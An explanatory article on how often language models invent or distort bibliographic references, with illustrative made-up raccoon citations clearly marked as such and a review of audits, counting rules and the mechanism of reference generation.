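# Whether language models can cite real sources for facts they get right, and why they invent references

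## What is asked of a model when it is asked for a source?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to look up facts. When users ask where a fact comes from, the chatbot usually supplies references that give each source's authors, title, year and journal. Some of those references describe works that do not exist. People commonly call these "hallucinated references", though researchers use the term in several senses.

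Suppose a user asks a chatbot where raccoons live, and it answers that they live mostly in woodland near water and in marshes, and also do well on farmland and in towns. This answer is correct. *Procyon lotor* (Tesky 1995), the US Forest Service's account of the species, describes raccoons as most abundant near water, especially in bottomland forest along streams, in hardwood swamps and in marshes, and as common on farmland and in suburbs. Texas Tech University's *Northern Raccoon* adds heavily wooded residential areas in cities. Animal Diversity Web's *Procyon lotor*, an online encyclopedia entry, reports an average of 50 raccoons per square kilometre in marshes and other wet lowlands, and up to 69 in suburbs.

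The user then asks for three scientific papers that back up the answer, and the chatbot returns a tidy list. The references here are made up for illustration, and no such papers exist:

- Made up: Harwick, D. L., and P. R. Osterman. 1996. Habitat selection by raccoons in a bottomland hardwood forest. Journal of Wildlife Management 60(3): 512–521.
- Made up: Delacourt, M. E. 2003. Raccoon densities along an urban–rural gradient. Journal of Mammalogy 84(2): 640–651.
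- Made up: Vantrill, T. J., and R. Okafor-Lindh. 2011. Use of marsh and farmland by Procyon lotor. American Midland Naturalist 165(1): 98–110.

The references look real because the journals exist, the volume numbers fit the years, and a zoologist could well have written papers with these titles. The user would have to search for the papers to discover that they don't exist.

In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) tested almost the same exchange, but about rosacea, a skin disease, instead of raccoons. With web search off, they asked three chatbots 20 questions from the public and requested full references only after each answer was complete. They looked up the resulting 298 references by hand. The share that matched no publication varied by model.

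### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary. After "Raccoons are usually found near", for example, "water" gets a high probability and "trombones" gets almost none. The program picks one of the more likely pieces, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The model produces a reference to a paper about raccoons in the same way it produces a sentence about raccoons.

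The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusted until the predictions fitted the training text well. Without search or supplied documents, a model answers from memory, in the loose sense that it has only the conversation and these parameters to work from. It can reproduce some passages word for word, particularly ones that occur often in the training data, but the parameters do not store the training texts as separate documents, so the model cannot look up a paper and copy its title.

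A search-augmented chatbot sends a query to a search engine or database and gives the model the text of the retrieved pages along with the question. The model generates its answer in the same loop as before, but it can now copy a page's title, authors and address from that text. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that this improves accuracy but doesn't eliminate errors, because the model still produces its answer by predicting likely words. In one of Shao's examples, from February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact.

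### Four tests for a citation

A citation uses a reference to back a particular claim. When a model is asked for a source, its citation can be right or wrong on four separate points: whether the work exists, whether the details given for it are correct, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model's answer came from it.

The three made-up raccoon papers fail the test of existence, so there is nothing to check for support. Invented references in real papers can be cruder. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reproduces one from a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The reference credits an article on avatars in virtual environments to "John Smith and Jane Doe", but the journal volume it names contains no such article.

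A reference can also point to a real work but get some details wrong. *Procyon lotor* (Lotze and Anderson, 1979) is an eight-page account of the raccoon, number 119 in the series Mammalian Species. A chatbot might cite it like this (I made up the wrong details): Lotze, J. H., and S. Anderson. 1987. Procyon lotor. Journal of Mammalogy 119: 1–8. The year and the journal are wrong, but a reader who searches for the authors and the title will probably still find the work. People have always made such mistakes too. Animal Diversity Web lists the Forest Service account of the raccoon under "League, K. 2005", but the account itself is credited to Julie Tesky and dated 1995. The listing is wrong unless an earlier version of the account carried another name.

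A source supports a claim if a reader would find the claim stated or clearly implied there. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, describe a simple check from earlier work by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues: put the source P and the statement s into the sentence "According to P, s" and ask whether a person would accept it. For example, Raymond Greenwood's "Foods of prairie raccoons during the waterfowl nesting season" (Journal of Wildlife Management, 1981) is a real paper, which Tesky cites on the birds' eggs that raccoons eat. If a chatbot cited it for the claim that raccoons are most abundant in bottomland forest, every detail of the citation could be correct, but the reader would find a paper about diet.

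A claim can pass this check and still be false. The April Fool's story about the bees, for example, fully supports the claim that bees power computers. A supporting source gives the reader a text to judge the claim by and someone other than the chatbot to hold responsible for it.

A small audit shows that several of these failures can occur in a single list. *Just because an LLM said it doesn’t mean it’s true*, a 2024 blog post, describes asking Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of that year, for the studies behind its statement that ready-made clothing had declined in quality. The model listed six, only one of which was a real work that contained what the model had claimed for it. Three did not exist. One of the real ones, a McKinsey report, had the wrong year in its title, and the blogger could not find the claimed decline in quality in it. The model also cited two reports for the finding that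 people wear a garment 36% fewer times before discarding it than they did 15 years earlier. The figure is on page 19 of one of them, from the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, but the blogger found nothing on the subject in the other.

That leaves provenance, meaning the training texts or retrieved pages the answer came from. Tesky writes that raccoons are choosy when food is plentiful but otherwise "eat whatever is available", and the Texas Tech University page has almost the same sentence word for word. Suppose a model trained on both pages outputs that sentence from memory and cites Tesky. The work exists, the citation details are right, and the work fully supports the claim. If the Texas Tech page influenced the output more, the citation fails only on provenance, and a reader could not tell that from the citation.

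Worledge and colleagues call a source that supports an output "corroborative" and a training source that strongly influenced the output "contributive", and they fit both into one scheme. A function v(z, s) scores each pairing of a piece of the answer, z, with a candidate source, s, and every pair that scores at or above a chosen cutoff counts as an attribution. For corroborative sources, v measures whether the text of s implies z, while for contributive sources it measures roughly whether the model would still have produced z had s not been in its training data. A supporting source need not be in the training data, and methods for tracing influence sometimes flag training texts that have nothing to do with the content of the answer.

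The same split between provenance and support exists when a model is given documents. *ContextCite* (2024) presents a method for tracing a statement to the supplied text that caused it. The method can expose a misreading because it finds the passage the model misinterpreted, even when a search for supporting text would find nothing. For instance, the Texas page says raccoons live in even the driest desert spots, wherever people have brought in water with windmills, pumps or tanks. A search-augmented model might retrieve that page and write that raccoons never live in deserts, citing the page. The citation would correctly identify where the model got the statement, even though the page contradicts it.

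For most purposes, a reader needs a source that exists, is cited correctly and supports the claim. If someone wants to check whether raccoons live in marshes, a citation to Tesky is just as useful if the model learned the fact from a children's encyclopedia. Provenance, meaning where the model learned the fact, matters to people who want to explain or repair the model's behaviour, for example by finding the training texts behind a piece of misinformation. Worledge and colleagues also point to legal drafting, where a lawyer may need to know both that a document complies with local law and which earlier documents it borrows from.

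Users often ask where an answer came from without meaning to. In a follow-up request, Uçar and colleagues asked their chatbots for "the specific external references used", but search was off, so the chatbots had used none. At best, they could name works that fitted the answer they had already given. The graders sensibly checked whether those works existed and whether the details were right.

A model can name a real, relevant source and still give a wrong answer. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) put 160 farming questions to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and graded separately whether the answer was correct, whether each reference existed, and whether it contained what the model claimed. For a question about phosphorus and soil carbon, the model named a real journal article that the team's agricultural scientist judged very good evidence on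 the question, but the model's answer was wrong and made no use of the article.

### Invented and distorted references

An invented reference cites a work that does not exist, while a distorted reference cites a real work but gets one or more details wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. A distorted reference wastes some of the reader's time, but an invented one leaves the claim with no source.

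The two can be hard to tell apart. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hallucinated reference from a published computing education paper. The reference's title, "Conversing with Copilot", belongs to a real article from 2023, but the reference is dated 2024 and lists three people who did not write the article and who, as far as Denny and colleagues could find, have never published together. It only just counts as distorted under the definitions here, because the title still leads to one identifiable work.

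Studies that count "hallucinated" references settle such cases by rule, and the rules differ:

- Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, count any inaccuracy as a hallucination, down to a typo in a page number, and keep the word "fabrication" for works that do not exist.
- Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, score title, authors, identifier, venue and year as 1 if they match the record and 0 if they do not, then multiply. A single 0 makes the reference "fake", with some allowance for variant spellings of names and for preprints that later appeared in journals.
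- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, require that no matching paper can be found, or that a similar paper exists but at least two key details are wrong.
- *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (2026) also sets the bar at two errors, among title, first author and year.
- Uçar and colleagues count only references with no corresponding publication, and file the rest of the faulty ones under "inaccurate". Graders with the same initials and specialities worked on the scabies study, so the rule can change even between what look like sister projects.

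Erik Fritzell's "Habitat use by prairie raccoons during the waterfowl breeding season", a real paper from 1978, makes a convenient test piece. Imagine one reference to it with only the year wrong, and another with a reworded title and the wrong author but the correct journal, volume and pages. The rules then give these verdicts on whether the reference is "hallucinated" or "fake":

| Study | Wrong year only | Wrong title and author | No such paper |
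|---|---|---|---|
| Seifi and Seyfi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sakai and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uçar and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

Denny and colleagues count a reference as invented only if repeated searches turn up no valid record and it contains information they can show to be false, so leaving out an author is not enough. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) reports invented references separately from errors in real ones, which avoids the problem in one of the early counts.

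The reported error rate depends heavily on the rule for counting a reference as wrong. Of the 300 references that Seifi and Seyfi collected from three models answering from memory, 55.0% contained some error and 28.3% matched no publication. The gap is wider in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026), a test on orthopaedic guidelines, where 7.13% of 2,736 references were invented but only 49.34% were correct in every detail. That model's rate of "hallucinated citations" could be reported as 7% or 51%, depending on whether the term covers only invented references or any reference with an error.

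## How often do models invent references when they answer from memory?

Published rates of invented references range from under 1% to about 95%. Some of that spread comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from what the researchers asked for and how they checked the results.

### The first careful count

In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder gave 42 essay topics to GPT-3.5, then the free ChatGPT model, and GPT-4, then the paid one. The topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes, were typical of first-year writing courses in the US. Each prompt asked for a paper of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers contained 636 references. Walters and Wilder searched for every one in Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat and elsewhere, and checked the relevant journal issue before calling an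 article invented. They counted a reference as real if they found a work with roughly the right title and authors, even if other details were wrong.

By that rule, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414. Most of the improvement was in journal articles, where the invented share fell from 73% to 18%. Both models invented books less often than articles (23% for GPT-3.5 and 8% for GPT-4). Both invented 70% of their book chapters, though there were only 33 chapters in the whole set.

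Across six earlier studies that Walters and Wilder pooled, 51% of 732 references were invented. The rates ranged from 17% in a medical study to 94% in a geography study with only 18 references. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, but the hand checking was better than in most of the larger studies that followed.

### Two large audits from 2026

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. In each prompt, they named a field and a representative paper from it, and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references. A program searched for each title in DBLP (an index of computer science papers), in Google Scholar and, if those failed, on the open web. It marked a reference invalid if it found no title that was more than 90% the same, character by character. Of the 331,809 references it could read, it marked 50.29% invalid.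 The team checked 400 of these by hand and agreed with the program on 392.

DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate, 14.23%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the highest, 94.93%. Claude Sonnet 4 came in at 21.84% and GPT-5 at 50.92%. These headline rates mix two kinds of run, though. In half the runs the team switched on web search together with step-by-step reasoning, and in the other half it left both off. For most models this made little difference, but GPT-5's rate was 42.54% with search off, and that is the better figure for its memory. The rates without search were:

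| Model | Released | Invalid references, search off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.68% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.43% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.83% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 42.28% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 42.54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 44.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.67% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | June 2025 | 75.77% |
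| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | April 2025 | 75.78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.26% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.47% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 95.27% |

Several of the models at the bottom are small, and UI-TARS is built to operate computer screens, so its poor recall of the research literature is unsurprising. But size can't fully explain the low rankings, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, is also at the bottom.

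The other audit covers more than computer science. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their families, on 101 topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate and environmental science, and artificial intelligence. In each prompt, Naser asked for at least eight papers and told the model to list only those it was confident existed. Software looked up 69,557 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored each against its best match, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 or more counted as confirmed. Naser's headline hallucination rates, which count every reference scoring below 80, range from 11.4% to 56.8%.

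Below the cut-off, however, there is a band from 65 to 79 that Naser calls "probable" matches. If those count as real, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%:

| Model | Unverified, cut-off at 80 | Unverified, cut-off at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
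| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The drop is so large because 58.3% of the "hallucinated" references fell in the probable band. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 75 references from that band. It judged 71 of them real, compared with 8 of 75 lower-scoring references. A language model is not an ideal judge of this, but the difference is large enough to trust the general result. Most of the references counted as hallucinated in the headline rates are probably distorted references to real works, or correct ones that the software failed to match.

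The looser cut-off also shrinks the differences between models. From GPT-4o-mini to its successor GPT-5-mini, the unverified share fell by 34 percentage points on the strict count but only 7 on the loose one. From Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, the share rose on both counts, so a newer model in the same family doesn't necessarily invent fewer references.

### A total that doesn't add up

Naser also compared two kinds of prompts for papers from memory. Half asked for the most important and influential work on a topic ("seminal"), and half asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 ("recent"). On the strict count, 55.0% of references were unverified for the seminal prompts and 74.1% for the recent ones. But the rate for the whole audit is 41.7%, which can't be an average of these two rates because it is lower than both.

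The likely explanation is a further set of prompts, in which Naser gave the model a list of candidate papers and asked it to pick the five most relevant. This task requires no memory of the literature. The audit collected 1,515 answers per model. Of these, 606 were answers from memory (101 topics, two ways of asking and three repeats), and 303 were control answers, which contained no references. The remaining 606 must have come from the list prompts.

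If the models followed instructions, each gave about 4,848 references from memory and 3,030 from the lists, so about 62% came from memory. If 65% of the references from memory were unverified, roughly midway between the two reported rates, and almost none of those from the lists were, the overall rate would be about 40%, close to the reported 41.7%. This is an inference from the counts, but it is hard to make the figures fit any other way.

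If it is right, Naser's rates by model understate how often the models failed from memory. Across all ten models, the strict rate would be about 65% instead of 42%, and the loose rate about 28% instead of 17%. The correction could be much larger for GPT-5-mini, which appeared to do best. It produced only 3,555 references, of which 406 (11.4%) went unverified. If it picked five papers from every list, 3,030 of its references came from the lists and only about 525 from memory. The 11.4% is therefore weak evidence for Naser's suggestion that OpenAI may have tuned the model to cite only when its confidence is high, though the suggestion may be true.

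### Why the two audits disagree

DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both audits. In Xu and colleagues' test with search off, Llama's rate was three times DeepSeek's (44.22% against 14.68%). On Naser's strict count the two were much closer, at 33.5% and 28.9%, and on the loose count Llama did slightly better. Since the models were the same, differences between the tests must explain most of the change in the gap.

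One difference is the matching rule. Take Erik Fritzell's 1978 paper "Habitat use by prairie raccoons during the waterfowl breeding season" again, with two distorted references to it, both made up for illustration:

- Made up: the exact title, but with the wrong author and the wrong year. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so they would pass it as valid. Naser's score would be 60 for the title and nothing for the rest, which fails even the looser cut-off.
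- Made up: the right author and year, but with the title "Habitat selection of prairie raccoons in the breeding season of waterfowl". The character-by-character comparison would reject this. Naser's title score depends on the words the two titles share, here 7 of 13, which gives 32 points out of 60. With 40 points for the author and year, the reference scores 72 and lands in the probable band.

Walters and Wilder required a near match on title and author together, so they would probably have reached the opposite verdict from Xu and colleagues on both. None of the three rules is therefore consistently stricter than the others, and no single correction converts one study's rate into another's.

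The prompts also differed in how strongly they pressed the models for references. Xu and colleagues demanded an exact number of references, forbade an empty list, and told the model to output no apologies or explanations. A model that could recall only six suitable papers still had to list ten or thirty. Naser's prompt set a minimum but told the model to include only papers it was confident about. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five references, but GPT-3.5 gave fewer in 12 of its 42 papers.

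There is little evidence that requiring a fixed number of references caused the high rates in the first audit. If padding were the main problem, longer lists should have been worse, but asking for 30 references instead of 10 did not consistently raise the invalid share. Still, all three settings required a full list, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model can stop early. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline and say that rates may differ in real use, where people collect references while drafting an argument.

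The share of invalid references also varies by field. Averaged over the 13 models, it ranged from 28.80% in computation and language to 80.19% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4's share was 21.84% overall but 97.2% in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek V3.1 ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the catch-all category for other computer science.

These figures may depend less on the field than on the representative paper in each prompt. In networking, where 73.42% of references were invalid, the real title that the models returned most often was a specialised paper on traffic engineering for satellite networks. It is not a well-known paper, and it was probably the example from the prompt. In computation and language, the most frequent real title was the famous paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has a large related literature. When the example is obscure,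 the model has to recall obscure related papers. In artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 Fast was invalid, and manual checks showed that the model had assembled most of them from the example material in the prompt.

The fields in Naser's study differ less. The share of references that were unverified was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes the differences to training data. Papers on artificial intelligence are mostly free online and much discussed there, while structural engineers publish largely in subscription journals. These rates probably include the references from the supplied lists, so the order of the fields is more informative than the percentages.

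### Familiar topics, obscure topics

Comparing topics within one discipline shows the effect of topic more clearly. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025, with one general review and one specialised review on digital treatments for each of three mental disorders. Major depression is widely known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder is less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, is the least known and researched of the three. The prompts asked for at least 20 references, and the team searched for each reference by hand, using much the same rule as Walters and Wilder.

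Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were invented. The share was 6% for major depression (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). The rate rose sharply from major depression, a very familiar disorder, to binge eating disorder, but barely rose from there to body dysmorphic disorder.

Narrowing the question had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the invented share rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one, but for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32% to 24%. Each combination had only one review, so the 46% represents 11 invented references in a single document, and another run could easily have given a different result. The contrast between depression and the other disorders is based on more references and is statistically solid, at least for this model and these prompts.

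By contrast, one study found almost no invented references. In *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science*, Volk, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) held 40 scripted interviews with ChatGPT in October 2023, half with GPT-3.5 and half with GPT-4. They asked for references on three questions: what science communication is, what effects genetically modified food has, and whether astrology is reliable. Of the 664 references ChatGPT gave, only 4 (0.6%) did not exist, all from GPT-4.

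Six months earlier, Walters and Wilder had found rates of invented references of 55% and 18% with models of the same names. OpenAI may have updated the models in between, but the questions Volk and colleagues used were also very easy. They suggest that the rate was low because the topics were broad, with an established consensus and freely available reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization. The 40 interviews also repeated the same questions and produced nearly identical answers, so the 664 references very likely include the same works many times. The 0.6% rate shows that a model can name real sources for settled, much-discussed matters, but it is a poor guide to other topics. Even in this study, 27% of the links that ChatGPT supplied led to an error page.

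In the same interviews by Volk and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied 116 references that nobody had requested. This bears on another of Naser's conclusions, that models invent references only because somebody asks for references. Naser bases this on 3,030 control answers, none of which contained citations. But the control prompt told the models not to cite papers or authors, so the lack of citations mainly shows that they followed the instruction.

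### Old papers and new ones

References with more recent dates are also much more likely to be invalid. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 27.61% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, and the share rose steadily with the year to 98.75% for those dated 2025. The 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data can have held few papers from 2025, and most of those would have been too new for other texts to mention. An older paper has had time to appear in many reference lists, each of which gives the model another chance to learn its title and authors together.

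Because an invented paper has an invented date, the 98.75% figure measures how far a reader could trust a reference dated 2025, and only indirectly how well the models remembered papers from that year. The years with the least reliable references should also get later as companies train new models on later text. If a model were trained on text through 2026, its training data would cover papers from 2025 better, since they would be a year old, but would not include papers from 2027.

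Naser avoided the problem of invented dates by varying the request itself. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent work, by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) and 24 (Llama 4 Scout). Within a mixed list, however, the year on a single reference is a weak clue to whether it is real, since confirmed references were on average 11.7 years old and unconfirmed ones 10.5.

The facts about where raccoons live are old and settled, and public bodies have written them up, much as they have for astrology and genetically modified food. If the pattern carries over to zoology, a user who asks for standard accounts of the raccoon has a fair chance of getting real ones. Invented references are much more likely if the user asks for three papers since 2020 on raccoon densities in marshes, because that work is both specialised and recent. The model's answer about habitat could be equally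 correct in both conversations.

### Chatbots as people use them, and how old the figures are

In *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval*, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots, whereas the audits so far mostly sent prompts straight to the models. They collected 400 references across health, engineering, experimental sciences, social sciences and the humanities, and checked the author, year, title, source and location of each. Only 26.5% were right on all five, and nearly 40% were flawed or invented. Grok and DeepSeek invented none, while Copilot, Perplexity and Claude had the highest failure rates.

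Grok's clean record contrasts with the 80.26% for Grok 4 Fast in the audit by Xu and colleagues. The versions and prompts differed, and a free chatbot may search the web without being asked. Perplexity is built around search and still did badly. The comparison therefore gives students some indication of which free chatbot served people better at the time, but it doesn't show which answers came from memory and which from web searches.

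None of these figures describes the models in use at the end of 2026. Xu and colleagues tested models released up to September 2025. Naser included a few slightly later ones, such as Kimi K2.5, but left out specialised reasoning models and the largest systems of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. Newer models may well invent fewer references, but the results for the two Haiku models are a reason to test that before relying on it.

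## How is an invented reference put together?

A model generates a reference one piece at a time, and each piece only has to be likely given the text before it. The first of the made-up raccoon papers can be taken apart field by field:

- Made up: Harwick, D. L., and P. R. Osterman. 1996. Habitat selection by raccoons in a bottomland hardwood forest. Journal of Wildlife Management 60(3): 512–521.

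The conversation contains an answer about raccoon habitat and a request for scientific papers, so a surname is likely to come next. If training left no strong trace of any particular raccoon study, many surnames are about equally likely, and the program picks one, say Harwick. It then adds initials and a co-author, as in most references, and a year, say 1996. That year is plausible because biologists published raccoon field studies throughout the later twentieth century (Erik Fritzell in 1978, for example, and Raymond Greenwood in 1981).

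Fritzell's title begins "Habitat use by prairie raccoons", and many wildlife papers have titles of this form, so "Habitat selection by raccoons" is a likely continuation. "Bottomland hardwood forest" is also likely, because raccoons are abundant there. The model's correct information about raccoons makes the invented title more convincing.

The Journal of Wildlife Management published Greenwood's paper and suits this one too. The journal and year nearly determine the volume, because the journal publishes one volume a year and volume 60 is 1996. Page numbers continue from one issue to the next, so an article in the third issue should start several hundred pages in, and ten pages is a normal length.

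In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

P(reference) = P(authors) × P(year | authors) × P(title | authors, year) × P(journal | authors, year, title) × …

Each factor here is the probability of a piece of text, not the probability that the paper exists, and no step compares the finished reference with a list of real papers.

Suppose there are ten plausible choices for each of author, year, title and journal, and that ten of the 10,000 possible combinations are real papers. A model that chose each field separately and at random would land on a real paper one time in 1,000. Models do much better than that on well-known papers, because the first field makes one continuation far more likely than the rest. If the author names strongly predict the right title but only weakly predict the journal, the result is a distorted reference, and if they strongly predict neither, the result is an invented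 one.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe the same kind of recombination in references that failed their checks. They found real journals and conferences paired with titles those venues never published, and author lists that used surnames from the right research area but matched no paper. Other titles were close to paraphrases of real ones, and some DOIs had the right form but were invalid. A reader who checks one part of a reference at a time, such as whether the journal exists, will find nothing wrong with many of these references.

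### Famous papers come out better

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) measured how the accuracy of a reference depends on how well known the paper is. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. The prompt told the model to leave a field blank if unsure and to add no explanation. Niimi looked up all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct, 68 were distorted and 17 were invented.

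Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often a paper appears in GPT-4.1's training data, so Niimi used the paper's citation count as a stand-in. To measure fidelity, Niimi used a program that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar the generated reference was to the real one. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Across 81 references to real works, similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). The fitted line is

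similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

so each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2. The line predicts 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. The measure is forgiving, though. One reference scored 0.80 with the wrong co-authors, venue name, volume and pages.

Niimi also reports two thresholds. At about 90 citations, an S-shaped curve fitted to the data passes its midpoint, which Niimi interprets as the start of a shift from assembling references to recalling them. Beyond about 1,200 citations, according to Niimi, the model reproduces references almost word for word. References to the best-known papers can be that accurate. For a vision paper with 75,567 citations, GPT-4.1 listed all 12 authors in the right order.

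However, many papers above the upper threshold were still cited incorrectly. The threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper among the near-perfect references (1,248), and Niimi's examples of errors include papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. Niimi also split the references at the median of 818 citations and reported an average accuracy score for each half. Those averages imply that 12 of the 49 references in the upper half were fully correct, compared with 3 of the 34 real works in the lower half. References to highly cited papers were therefore correct considerably more often, but most still contained a mistake.

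### Titles first, numbers last

Niimi checked seven fields separately in each of the 68 distorted references. Titles and first authors became more accurate as citation counts rose, even among papers with fairly few citations. Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and lead authors in all sorts of writing but rarely giving the other details outside reference lists.

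The year had essentially no relation to the citation count (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model supplies a year in which the topic was active instead of recalling the paper's own date. The prompt may also have contributed to the errors, since it was a request for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi prints in full, the model gave the year as 2023 for a paper from 2020, 2021 or 2022. The field-by-field count also leaves out the 15 correct references, in which the year was right. Years may therefore be easier to recall than the experiment suggests.

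One of the four errors shows how a wrong field affects the ones after it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial networks" in volume 63 of Communications of the ACM in 2020. GPT-4.1 named the right journal but gave the year as 2023 and the volume as 66, which is the journal's volume for 2023. The year and volume of a reference can therefore match even when both are wrong.

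GPT-4.1 also changed the title to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first three words are the title of a 2014 paper by the same lead author, and the rest resembles the titles of surveys on the subject. The 2020 paper has 19,612 citations, so obscurity can't explain the error. Niimi attributes it to interference between similar, frequently mentioned papers. In a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory, stored patterns that are too alike can merge into a false one. Niimi offers this as an analogy, without evidence that GPT-4.1 works the same way.

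The experiment covers one model, one discipline and 100 references, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to zoology. But most field studies of raccoons are cited far less than the papers that GPT-4.1 reproduced well, so the pattern suggests that a model that recalls one of these studies may recall only its title and first author.

### A marketing paper and its parts

Niimi also asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a reference to a paper that does not exist. Niimi matched several of its parts to real works:

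| Field | Invented reference | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra, J. Sikora | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, the first two authors of a 2007 paper on product preferences |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", by Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee (2005) |
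| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | The journal exists |
| Year, volume and pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | None |

Chitturi and Raghunathan appear together in the right order, but with the wrong initials. Once the model had produced the first surname, the second would be likely to follow, because the two names occur together in every reference to their 2007 paper. That paper is unrelated to RFM analysis. Niimi names no source for the other two authors.

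The first four words of the invented title, through "Using", match the 2005 paper's title (CLV stands for customer lifetime value). The rest replaces the rare phrase "iso-value curves" with words that would suit almost any paper about customer data. The specific part of a title is harder for a model to recall than a common opening, and the model can always produce a generic ending instead. The numbers are plausible too, since the journal had reached volume 14 by 2013.

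Niimi found these counterparts by looking for real works that resemble the output. The resemblance is good evidence that the reference is a composite, but it doesn't prove which training texts the model drew on. For example, the model may have taken "Chitturi" and "Raghunathan" together from another source.

### More distortion than invention

Naser sorted the failed references from the ten-model audit, those with a match score below 80, into four categories:

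| Naser's category | Score | Share of failed references |
|---|---|---|
| Probably real | 65–79 | 58.3% |
| Near miss (a corrupted version of a real title) | 50–64 | 31% |
| Distant chimera (loosely inspired by real work) | 30–49 | 4.7% |
| Fabrication (no detectable resemblance) | Below 30 | 6.0% |

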